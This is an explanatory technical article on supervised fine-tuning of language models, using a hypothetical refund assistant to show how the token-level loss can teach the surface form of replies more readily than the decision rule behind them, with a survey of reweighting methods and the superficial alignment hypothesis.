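# Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations: what it teaches, and why it can copy the form of an answer without the rule behind it

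## What supervised fine-tuning is and where it sits in training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model to a task by training it on examples of that task. Each example, or demonstration, pairs a prompt with an output, and training raises the probability that the model gives that output after that prompt. Developers use SFT to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, writes in a house style or operates software. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) ranks SFT among the most widely used procedures for adapting a model that has already learned from general text.

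### From predicting text to copying answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for five of the models and 64,256 for the smallest. At each step, the model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred steps.

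Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters to make each token that actually comes next slightly more probable. The K2 Team used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing for its largest model. DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens, including images, for the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to do anything else.

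A base model makes a poor assistant. Given a customer's complaint, it may well produce a second complaint instead of a reply, because complaints on the web come in threads. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A base model may also lack the format a task requires. For *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the team built a text-only web browser that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could use to answer questions. The browser accepted only a short list of commands, such as one to search and one to quote a passage. GPT-3 had not learned the format of these commands, so the team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and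 trained the model on them.

SFT uses the same training method as pretraining, but on different text. The model still predicts one token at a time, and the developers now score its predictions on the tokens of the demonstrated output. The score is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each of those tokens.

In the study of control, a policy maps each situation to probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus what the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. People also have policies in this sense, so we can compare the policy of the demonstrator (the person or model that produced the demonstrations) with that of the model that copies them.

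### From steering wheels to instructions

The idea is older than language models. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction a vehicle should travel. Pomerleau trained it on simulated road images, which took hours of computing to generate, and multilane roads or open country would have needed far more elaborate simulation. Two years later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described using a human driver's steering as the training signal instead. The network received the latest 30-by-32-pixel camera image and had to reproduce the driver's current steering direction. After about five minutes of training on a person driving at four miles per hour, it could steer the van alone at up to twenty.

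The network went wrong on one dirt road that had poorly defined edges and a distinct ditch along its right side. It drove well in one direction and swerved from side to side in the other. When Pomerleau examined its internal units, he found that they responded weakly to the road and strongly to the ditch, which was on the left on the return trip. The human driver had been following the road during training, but following the ditch called for the same steering, and the ditch was easier to detect.

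Researchers in the 1990s used the name behavioural cloning for learning a policy from recordings of what a skilled person did. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) describe an experiment in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft thirty times through the same flight plan. The simulator logged their control actions and the state of the aircraft, about 90,000 events in all, and a learning program turned the logs into decision trees. One pilot's take-off rule was roughly to wait until the aircraft was moving, pull the stick back until the nose reached an elevation of 4, and then level the pitch. A person can read such a rule and its threshold directly from the tree, but can't do the same with a language model, which stores what it has learned across billions of parameters.

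Cloning appealed to these researchers because people have skills they cannot put into words. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, wrote that operators can demonstrate how to control a complex system but often cannot fully describe how they do it. Sammut gives the example of dockside container cranes, where some operators outperform both their colleagues and the automatic controllers but cannot explain how.

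Researchers later applied the method to text, using language models. Nakano and colleagues use "behavior cloning" and "supervised fine-tuning" for the same thing. In their browser, the situation was a written summary of the question and current page, and the action was the command the human had issued. In the same year, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 existing language datasets that they had rephrased as instructions, a procedure they named instruction tuning. The model improved on types of task absent from the tuning data, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without worked examples in the prompt.

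Ouyang and colleagues turned from academic datasets to requests typed by OpenAI's customers. They hired 40 contractors, whose demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to get what they call a supervised policy. The contractors also ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the team produced InstructGPT using reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on its own outputs using a score for each, here supplied by the reward model. Contractors preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion, but this was the result of the whole procedure, not SFT alone. The choice of demonstrations also made some difference. On customers' prompts, GPT-3 did slightly worse after tuning on two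 public instruction collections than after tuning on the contractors' answers.

### The usual order, and an exception

The usual order in 2026 is still pretraining, then SFT, then RL. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls SFT followed by RL and on-policy distillation "the standard paradigm". In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own text, as in RL, but a teacher model provides a correction for each token. SFT instead trains the model on a set of finished texts.

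Other developers vary the details. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) makes SFT the first stage after pretraining and uses it to cover areas from mathematics and software engineering to role-play and safety, in about one and a half passes over the data. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from South Korea's SK Telecom, describes two rounds of SFT followed by several rounds of RL. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a set of specialist models each go through SFT and then RL, and on-policy distillation replaces a later RL stage.

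The K2 Team reversed the order for its largest model, running RL first and adding SFT at the end to close gaps found in testing. One gap was in formatting commands for Terminus-2, a harness, which is software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Terminus-2 requires commands in a particular structured format and rejects any response it cannot parse. Rejections fell from 3.26 per trial after RL to 0.11 after SFT on recordings of agents working in that harness. The whole SFT stage used 330 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the number used in pretraining.

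The distinction between base and fine-tuned models has become less clear. The K2 Team put instruction-following data into the pretraining corpus and records of agents at work into mid-training, an intermediate stage with more carefully selected text. A model may therefore have trained on many demonstrations before SFT officially begins, which makes it harder to tell whether SFT taught it any ability it shows afterwards.

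### Who writes the demonstrations

People still write some demonstrations. According to a Contrary Research profile, Mercor connects AI laboratories with experts in particular fields for post-training work, including SFT. Fast Company Middle East describes how such work has moved from labelling pictures as cat or dog to helping models answer high-school mathematics questions and communicate in many languages.

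Other models now write a large share of demonstrations. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning demonstrations have typically come from frontier models or automated pipelines. The K2 Team relied mainly on two models from other developers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to invent tasks and produce step-by-step records of attempts at them. The team trained on all of these records, including the failures, for most of the SFT stage, then replayed only the correct ones during the last 50 billion tokens. So a demonstration is any text the model is trained to reproduce, whether or not it is correct. Mixtures of sources are also common. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining hand-annotated material, such as mathematics competitions and qualification examinations, with synthetic reasoning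 and with short, direct answers from open-source models.

The model can also supply its own demonstrations, if they are filtered. Yu and colleagues describe methods that keep the answers a model got right and have it rewrite others using the reference answer as a guide. The aim is to avoid training on text unlike the model's own writing, which can damage abilities it already has. In Phan and colleagues' method, the model first attempts a problem unaided. If every attempt fails, it later tries again with part of a reference solution as a hint. A hinted answer that scores higher than all the unaided ones becomes a training target, paired with the original problem without the hint.

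### The refund assistant

A demonstration records what the demonstrator did but often leaves out the reasons. Reasoning demonstrations include a worked rationale before the answer, but records of ordinary work rarely do.

For example, a shop might want a refund assistant and have years of answered requests to train it on. In each demonstration, the prompt contains the customer's message, the purchase date and the request date, and the output is the reply a staff member sent. The staff all approved refunds for purchases at most 30 days old and escalated other requests to a supervisor, but nobody ever wrote this rule down. In two of the replies, staff followed the rule without mentioning the 30-day limit. They thanked a customer with a nine-day-old kettle for writing in, said they were sorry about the kettle and told the customer the money was on its way. They thanked and apologized to a customer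 with a four-month-old toaster in the same words, but said a supervisor would be in touch.

The surface form of these replies consists of their visible properties, such as greeting, tone, length and layout. If the assistant issues refunds by calling a payment program, the surface form also includes the syntax of the call. The decision rule is what the staff used to choose between approving and escalating. The decision boundary is where that rule switches from one action to the other, which here is between purchases 30 and 31 days old. If the staff had also applied a price limit, the boundary would depend on both age and price.

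An assistant can write flawlessly worded replies and still make the wrong decisions. It might choose the outcome almost at random, or it might learn that old purchases go to a supervisor but put the cutoff at day 45 instead of day 30. In the second case, it would handle the kettle and the toaster correctly but wrongly approve every request for a purchase 31 to 45 days old. A manager reading a sample of replies would notice a bad tone within minutes, but would notice the wrong cutoff only if they knew the rule and the sample included purchases of that age.

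SFT makes the staff's replies more probable, including their thanks, regrets and outcomes. The model may learn only the surface form of these replies, or it may also learn the decision rule behind them, with its boundary in the right place.

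## What the training objective rewards, token by token

SFT scores a model by its log loss, added up over the demonstrated output. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the output tokens, the loss on one demonstration is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the model's probability for a token given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the chance that the model would write the output word for word, so lowering the loss means making the whole demonstration more likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.95 costs 0.05 nats, one at 0.5 costs 0.693, and one at 0.01 costs 4.6.

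The formula has no term for whether the refund was correct. A decision affects the loss only through the tokens that express it.

Developers mask the prompt tokens, as *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, so the model receives the customer's message and the two dates as input but is not trained to predict them. The purchase date therefore matters in training only to the extent that it helps the model predict the reply. For agents, which alternate between writing text and receiving results from software, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) also mask user messages and tool output in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*.

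The model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different. This method, known as teacher forcing, lets the software score every position in one pass, but it gives the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. It also means that only the first token that reveals the outcome tests whether the model can make the decision. The staff's replies about the kettle and the toaster were similar until one promised the money and the other mentioned a supervisor. Once "a supervisor" is in the text, any competent model can add "will be in touch" without knowing anything about a 30-day limit.

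### The correction at each token

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit determines the direction and size of the correction. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this gradient as the token's probability, minus one if it is the demonstrated token. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient.

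Suppose the outcome of a refund request depends on one token, "refunded" or "escalated". The model assigns them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The staff member wrote "escalated", so training pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 0.6, the logit for "refunded" down with a strength of 0.5, and all other logits down with a combined strength of 0.1.

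Training corrects the model more strongly on tokens to which it gave a lower probability. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) attribute both the strength and the fragility of SFT to this. It lets a model learn new behaviour quickly, but a token can be improbable either because it carries new information or because the demonstrator made an odd choice or a mistake. If the model gave a probability of 0.1 to both one employee's sign-off, "cheers", and an escalation, the correction is 0.9 for each.

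### Matching the demonstrator's probabilities

Over many demonstrations, the loss has a second reading. Take one situation, and let q(v) be the probability that the demonstrator writes token v there and p(v) the model's probability. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σᵥ q(v) log p(v) = −Σᵥ q(v) log q(v) + Σᵥ q(v) log (q(v) / p(v))

The first term on the right is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is and which training the model cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from demonstrator to model, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the demonstrator's. Minimizing the expected loss therefore means minimizing this divergence, and summing over positions extends the result to whole replies.

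If half the staff write "regards" and half write "best wishes", a model does best by giving each a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is then 0.693 nats, and more training can't reduce it. The two dates in the prompt settle the refund decision, so the entropy there is zero and a perfect model would have no loss. A loss of 0.693 nats is therefore ideal at the sign-off but no better than a coin flip at the decision, and a developer can't tell from the loss alone which case they have.

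Ruan and colleagues describe the gradient as driving the demonstrated token's probability towards one at every position, which eliminates the alternatives. That is right for a single demonstration. If the same situation recurs with different continuations, the loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability proportional to how often it appears. But most long prefixes occur only once in a dataset, so a model trained on the data many times may well become certain about choices the demonstrator made arbitrarily.

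### A refund reply in numbers

Suppose a refund reply has 60 tokens, one of which states the decision. At the start of training, the other 59 have a loss of 1.0 nat each, and the model assigns equal probability to each possible decision. By the end, it has learned both the form and the decision.

| | Loss before (nats) | Loss after (nats) | Improvement (nats) | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
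| 59 form tokens | 59.000 | 2.950 | 56.050 | 98.8% |
| 1 decision token | 0.693 | 0.010 | 0.683 | 1.2% |
| Whole reply | 59.693 | 2.960 | 56.733 | 100% |

Developers usually watch the average loss per token, which falls here from 0.995 to 0.049. If the model had learned the form perfectly well but nothing about the decision, the average would have fallen to 0.061, which would be hard to tell apart from 0.049 on a training chart.

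Learning the 30-day rule also reduces the loss less when approvals and escalations are not evenly split. If staff approve 90 per cent of requests, a model can ignore the dates and give approval a probability of 0.9 every time. Its loss is then 0.105 nats on each approval and 2.303 on each escalation, or 0.325 on average. Learning the rule can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.325 nats per reply, or about 0.005 per token.

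At that point, the corrections also balance. In ten replies, nine approvals each push the approval token up by 0.1, and one escalation pushes it down by 0.9. Raising or lowering the probability of approval for every request no longer reduces the loss. The loss can fall further only if the model starts to treat requests differently based on the age of the purchase or anything else in the data that correlates with it.

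The decision token's share of the training signal grows as the model learns the form. At the start, the 59 form tokens have probabilities of about 0.37, so their corrections add up to about 37, against 0.5 for the decision token. When the loss on each form token has fallen to 0.05 nats, their corrections add up to only 2.9, and the decision token, if still unlearned, supplies around 15 per cent of the total. This is a rough measure, since corrections from different tokens can reinforce or cancel each other in the parameters they share. The model tends to learn the form first, so a developer who stops training when the loss curve flattens may stop just as the decision token begins to supply a substantial share of the signal.

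Losses in real training are similarly uneven. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) took about 500,000 mathematics problems and collected correct worked solutions from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They then fine-tuned four base models on each set of solutions. For Qwen3-8B, one of these base models, about 55 per cent of the tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions had a loss below 0.1 nats before training, and about 75 per cent did afterwards. Words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Another", still had an average loss of about 1.5 nats after training, down from 3.5.

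Average loss was a poor guide to ability. It settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss-120b solutions, yet all four models did better on mathematics tests after training on the gpt-oss-120b solutions. Llama3.1-8B averaged 50.5 per cent with these and 29.5 per cent with DeepSeek-R1's. Li, Xi and colleagues say the loss is lower on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions because they contain more routine tokens, which pull the average down. Under the KL reading, two demonstrators with different entropies also have different minimum losses, so a lower loss does not show that a model has learned its teacher's methods better. The team attributes the lower test scores to DeepSeek-R1's tendency to jump to new ideas without working them through, which the fine-tuned models copied. Removing the solutions with the most of this jumping raised average scores by up to 3.6 points.

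### The right decisions are at the minimum

The objective also rewards matching the demonstrator's decisions, because the KL divergence reaches zero only if the model matches the demonstrator everywhere, including at the decision token. The model can reduce its loss by 0.325 nats at that token, far less than the 56 nats available for form, but it can make both reductions. If the 0.05 nats left on each form token are only ordinary variation among the staff, the decision is the only thing left to improve.

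Log loss also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An assistant that has put the cutoff at day 45 might give approval a probability of 0.99 for a 40-day-old purchase. If the staff escalated that request, the loss is at least 4.6 nats, and the correction is close to its maximum of one. With enough requests of that age, a flexible enough model and enough training, the cutoff will move to day 30.

But such requests may be rare. If one request in 500 falls between days 31 and 45, the wrong cutoff adds only about 0.009 nats to the average loss per reply, and a file of 1,000 replies contains about two examples that could correct it. A large model could simply memorize both examples. The rule is hard to learn because there is little data, some cases are missing from it, and each decision contributes little of the training signal.

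### Examples that stay unlearned

Models do not always learn even the examples they are trained on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 families until the loss stopped falling. They then turned each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the correct option and plausible wrong answers as the others. An example counted as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, which with five attempts means never. Across ten datasets, 15.3 per cent of examples were unlearned, give or take 2.1 points.

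The team traced these failures to five causes and tried a remedy for each. Some examples relied on facts that the base model lacked. Extra passes over the same demonstrations barely helped, whereas further pretraining on documents about the missing facts raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9.4 to 14.1 points. Other examples contradicted something the base model was already confident about, and further pretraining also helped with these, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. When the model was trained on datasets one after another, later material displaced what it had learned from earlier material. Shuffling and resampling the data partly prevented this.

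The remaining two causes are the most likely to affect a refund rule. One is demonstrations that contradict each other, as when one employee refunds a 35-day-old purchase out of kindness and another escalates a purchase just like it. Keeping conflicting examples in separate training batches raised Qwen-7B's accuracy from 82.3 to 85.1 per cent. The other is too little training on rare or complex patterns. Varying the number of training passes by dataset raised the same model's accuracy from 88.2 to 90.1 per cent.

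These gains are mostly in average accuracy, so they support the five diagnoses only indirectly. The test also measures whether a model can recognize an answer rather than write it, and a model might fail it while giving the demonstrated text a high probability. Still, Xue and colleagues found that unlearned examples tended to be rare or knowledge-intensive, and that average scores could improve while these examples stayed unlearned.

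### Changing the weights

If decisions supply too little of the signal, developers can make them count for more by multiplying each token's loss by a weight. Ordinary SFT is the case where every weight is one. Finding the tokens that deserve a high weight is harder.

Using the model's own probabilities to weight tokens takes the least compute. *PriFT* (2026) lists several methods that favour tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, including dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which uses the probability itself as the weight. These methods aim to avoid damage from noisy demonstrations. But Yu and colleagues point out that it is difficult to distinguish a hard reasoning step from a noisy token by probability or loss alone.

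DFT would make the refund assistant worse. If the model again starts by giving approval a probability of 0.9 on every request, each approval in the data pushes it towards approving with a strength of 0.9 times 0.1, or 0.09. Each escalation pushes it back with a strength of 0.1 times 0.9, which is also 0.09. Since there are nine approvals for every escalation, the pushes no longer balance, and the model drifts towards approving everything.

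Li, Liang and colleagues tried DFT on an agent that repairs software. The agent solved 40 of 89 tasks, compared with 59 after ordinary SFT and 54 with no fine-tuning. In a typical case they examined, DFT gave the highest weights to dispensable words and fixed protocol text. Their alternative gives each turn of the agent's work a single weight. To compute it, the model before fine-tuning scores the demonstrated turn twice, the second time with a hint that reveals the next action. The weight is the total gain in probability from the hint, divided by the largest total gain possible. A turn whose wording follows from its action gets a high weight, and on other turns training holds the model closer to its original predictions.

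This method also solved 59 tasks, but its clearest benefit was preserving the model's old abilities rather than teaching it better decisions. Of 198 graduate-level science questions, the model answered 151 correctly before training, 150 after the weighted version and 133 after ordinary SFT. Giving every token the same intermediate weight of 0.35 solved only 50 repair tasks, so the placement of the weights mattered as well as their average size. With a second model, however, the method solved fewer repair tasks than ordinary SFT, 27 compared with 31.

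Other methods look directly for the tokens that decide the answer. Ruan and colleagues took correct solutions that a model had written itself, replaced each token in turn with the next most likely alternatives, and let the model finish the solution. They trained only on tokens where every replacement led to a wrong answer, typically under 12 per cent of the total. This beat ordinary SFT on average for all five models, by 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.5 for LLaMA3.1-8B. The test requires an answer that software can check, so in the refund case someone would first have to write down the rule.

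In some tasks, the decision has a fixed place in the output. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a model to label users' requests as safe or unsafe after some written reasoning. They averaged the loss separately over the reasoning, the label, the explanation and the formatting, then combined the averages, so that hundreds of reasoning tokens no longer diluted the loss on a one-word label. One comparison comes close to testing the effect of dilution directly. On a dataset of real chatbot conversations, a model trained to give only the label and explanation scored 81.25 out of 100 at finding unsafe requests. Adding reasoning to the demonstrations under the ordinary loss cut the score to 52.61, and averaging the losses separately raised it to 83.31. This was an extreme case; on another dataset, the same change in the loss raised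 the score only from 87.37 to 89.22.

Another approach is to drop bad decisions from the loss. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, collected 350 complete records of AI agents training other models, identified the decisions in them and had the model GLM-5.3 judge whether each was sound. They then fine-tuned GLM-5.3 itself on these records, computing the loss only on messages whose decisions had all passed and keeping the other messages as context. They tested the resulting agent on how well it could train a small model in ten hours.

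| Text that counted towards the loss | Share of tokens | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GLM-5.3) | – | 36.56 |
| All of the agent's messages | 100% | 45.61 |
| Messages without a tool failure | 89.15% | 45.12 |
| Steps judged most important to the task | 76.63% | 43.21 |
| Messages tied only to sound decisions | 75.48% | 48.24 |

Training only on steps selected for importance did worse than training on every step, while training on a similar amount of text selected for sound decisions did better. An important step can still be a bad one to copy. But because the mask works on whole messages, wording and formatting still make up much of what the model trains on, so the result supports removing bad decisions from the loss more than it supports concentrating on decision tokens. Li, He and colleagues point out that a weight of zero or more can weaken or cancel the push towards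 a demonstrated token but cannot turn it into a push away. The agent therefore does not learn to avoid the decisions that Zheng and colleagues masked.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a model on the decision token alone. Their assistant follows a group conversation and chooses at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is correct about 13 per cent of the time. They used Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or reason in writing first, and scored it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights both actions equally. Before training, the model scored 0.096 when it answered directly, because it nearly always spoke, and 0.536 when it reasoned first. Training on the decision token raised the direct score to 0.620 but lowered the score with reasoning to 0.367, and prompting the model to reason did not restore the earlier performance.

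Mendi and Bent then tried to preserve the model's reasoning by leaving its own written reasoning in each training example and applying the loss only to the decision that followed. The model still reasoned in about 99 per cent of test cases, but its decisions did not improve. The researchers had used only reasoning that had already led the model to the correct decision, to avoid teaching it to invent justifications for answers it had been given. The training set therefore contained none of the cases the model was getting wrong.

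## What demonstrations teach quickly: format, domain language and tool syntax

Fine-tuned models usually learn the form of their demonstrations early because the same form recurs across examples. In the refund data, every polite reply trains the assistant to use the same greeting, but only the requests near day 30 help it learn where the cutoff is. Tool calls repeat even more exactly than greetings.

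### A tool call, part by part

Suppose the shop connects its assistant to two programs, one that pays refunds and one that passes requests to a supervisor. For the nine-day-old kettle, the demonstrated output might contain this call:

`{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "48213", "amount": 39.00}}`

The call sits inside a chat template, a fixed layout that turns a conversation into a single string of tokens. Special markers show where each turn begins and ends, so the model can distinguish the customer's words from the shop's instructions, a program's results and its own output. Here the template would contain descriptions of the two programs, followed by the customer's message, the two dates and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The loss applies only to the tokens after that marker.

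| Part of the output | Does it vary between demonstrations? | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a call | No | To write a call here instead of prose |
| Brackets, quotation marks, field names | Hardly | The syntax that the software accepts |
| Name of the program | Yes, between two options | How to spell both names, and perhaps when to use each |
| Order number | Yes, every time | To copy it from the prompt |
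| Amount | Yes | To copy the price, if staff always refunded in full |
| Marker that ends the turn | No | To stop, so that the software can run the program |

The brackets and field names are nearly identical in every call, so the corrections all push in the same direction and a few examples teach the model much of the format. The order number is new each time, so the model does best by copying it from the prompt. The model is less likely to get the refund amount right. If staff refunded the full price in every demonstration, the data doesn't show how much to refund a customer who sends back one of two kettles.

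The model chooses which program to call when it writes the first token that distinguishes that program's name from the others. A model that has learned everything except when to use each name will write calls that the payment software accepts, even for purchases it should have escalated. Deciding whether to call a program at all can be even harder, because it may depend on what the model already knows.

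If the model leaves out the final marker, it keeps writing. The most likely text after a tool call is a result, so the model may invent a confirmation that the money has gone out. Base models have a similar problem in ordinary conversation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that they tend to repeat the user's question and make up further questions. A simple template that marked the boundaries between question and answer was enough to get replies from them consistently.

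Demonstrations are hard to replace for teaching tool syntax, because the syntax is a convention that somebody chose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training agents, says that a model that has never seen a tool format will not invent it. The search agent it describes needed some SFT before it produced any well-formed output for RL to grade. The K2 Team's drop in rejected Terminus-2 commands was also a gain in syntax, and it doesn't show whether the commands were the right ones.

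Small choices in the template can also have large effects. Some models write out their reasoning in a marked block before they answer, but many demonstrations contain only the answer, so developers can either leave the block empty or omit it. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) compared the two. After fine-tuning on chemistry answers with no block, Llama-R1-8B never produced valid reasoning on chemistry questions, whereas with an empty block it still did so 71 per cent of the time. The empty block did not always preserve reasoning so well. Qwen3-8B uses an empty block by default, and after fine-tuning that way it wrote valid reasoning for only 60 per cent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 80 per cent of the problems overall but 98 per cent of those where its reasoning was intact, so it could still reason well but often did not.

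### Medical words and medical answers

Specialist vocabulary varies more than brackets do, but it also recurs across demonstrations. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 models on general instructions and on MedInstruct, a set of 52,000 synthetic medical instructions and answers. They used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all or most of a model's weights, and LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

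The LoRA models differed from the base model mainly in the first 5 per cent of each sentence. After that, they mostly wrote what the base model would have written. Full fine-tuning changed the wording throughout, which often made answers less accurate. When a fully tuned model got a fact wrong, the wrong words often came from a training answer about a similar subject.

The team then compared two models on medical questions, using GPT-4's ratings of qualities such as factuality, depth and clarity. A model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 general examples did better than one fully tuned on all 52,000 medical examples. So a model can absorb a lot of medical text in the right register without giving better medical answers. But the two models differed in training method as well as data, so the result can't be attributed to the medical demonstrations alone. GPT-4 also rated the written answers as a whole.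 Separating terminology from judgement would take two scores on the same cases, one for the use of terms and one for the diagnosis or treatment chosen.

The result does fit with Xue and colleagues' finding that repeating demonstrations does little to supply missing facts.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In their 2023 paper LIMA, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers and obtained a strong chat assistant. A thousand answers can't contain much of what such an assistant knows. The paper's superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use when responding to people.

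LIMA supported the hypothesis only indirectly, so Lin and colleagues looked for the change itself, one token at a time. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same question and the same answer so far, and ranked all the tokens by the probability the base model assigned them. They then looked up the rank of the token that the tuned model had chosen:

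- rank 1: the position is unshifted, because both models prefer the same token
- rank 2 or 3: the position is marginal
- rank 4 or lower: the position is shifted

If the tuned model opens with "Thank" and the base model ranks that word fortieth, the position is shifted. After "Thank you for", both models may well rank "your" first.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted and another 14.5 per cent were marginal. The shifted tokens mostly reflected style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember", "cannot" and the beginning of "apologize". Factual words were rarely shifted. In one answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the animal's size and weight were all at unshifted positions. Differences between the models were greatest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Some of the tuned models had been trained with RL as well as SFT, but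 Vicuna-7B and Mistral-Instruct, which had only SFT, showed a similar pattern.

If tuning changes so little, a good prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. With it, base models matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B in ratings of their answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a related experiment in which the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, and a much smaller tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. A few such words, mostly stylistic, were enough to give the large model a narrow range of likely continuations, as tuned models have.

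However, a very small share of shifted tokens can accompany a large change in behaviour, including a changed decision rule, because token-shift analysis counts positions without regard to their consequences. In a 60-token refund reply, 7.8 per cent is about five tokens, and one of those could be the decision. The decision might not even count as shifted. If the base model ranks "refunded" first and "escalated" second, and fine-tuning reverses them, the customer gets a different outcome but the position is classed only as marginal. The base model's predictions are also conditioned on the tuned model's earlier words, so once those words mention a supervisor, both models will predict the same rest of the sentence.

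### Repeating the test in 2026

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the same method in *The Imitation Game*. They turned programming-contest problems into everyday word problems with step-by-step solutions, then trained models on these with either SFT or GRPO, a form of RL. They compared each trained model with the one it started from.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
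| Llama-2 chat tuning (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| RL (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues found that many of the tokens SFT shifted came from the phrasing of the problems, including "requested", "allowed", "sequence" and "grid". RL shifted only a few tokens, including "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". They conclude that SFT taught the model a lot about how its training data was worded, while RL adjusted the reasoning.

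The word lists only weakly support this, because "sequence" and "grid" can matter to a solution as much as "count" does. RL also trains a model on its own text, so one would expect few large shifts whatever it learns. Test scores are better evidence. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of their own data and mathematics, the training loss fell from 0.92 to about 0.45 in the first 400 steps. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, rose by 5.5 points as the model adapted to the answer format. Accuracy on their own reasoning test rose by 3.3 points, and nearly all the gains came within the first 800 of about 1,500 steps.

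### Measuring how little a model needs

Part of the trouble with the hypothesis is that "knowledge", "abilities" and "format" have no agreed definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity of information. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program P that uses the model and reaches the target:

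C(T at δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

The hypothesis then becomes that many useful tasks would require a long program without the model but need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it, so the team searched for short ones.

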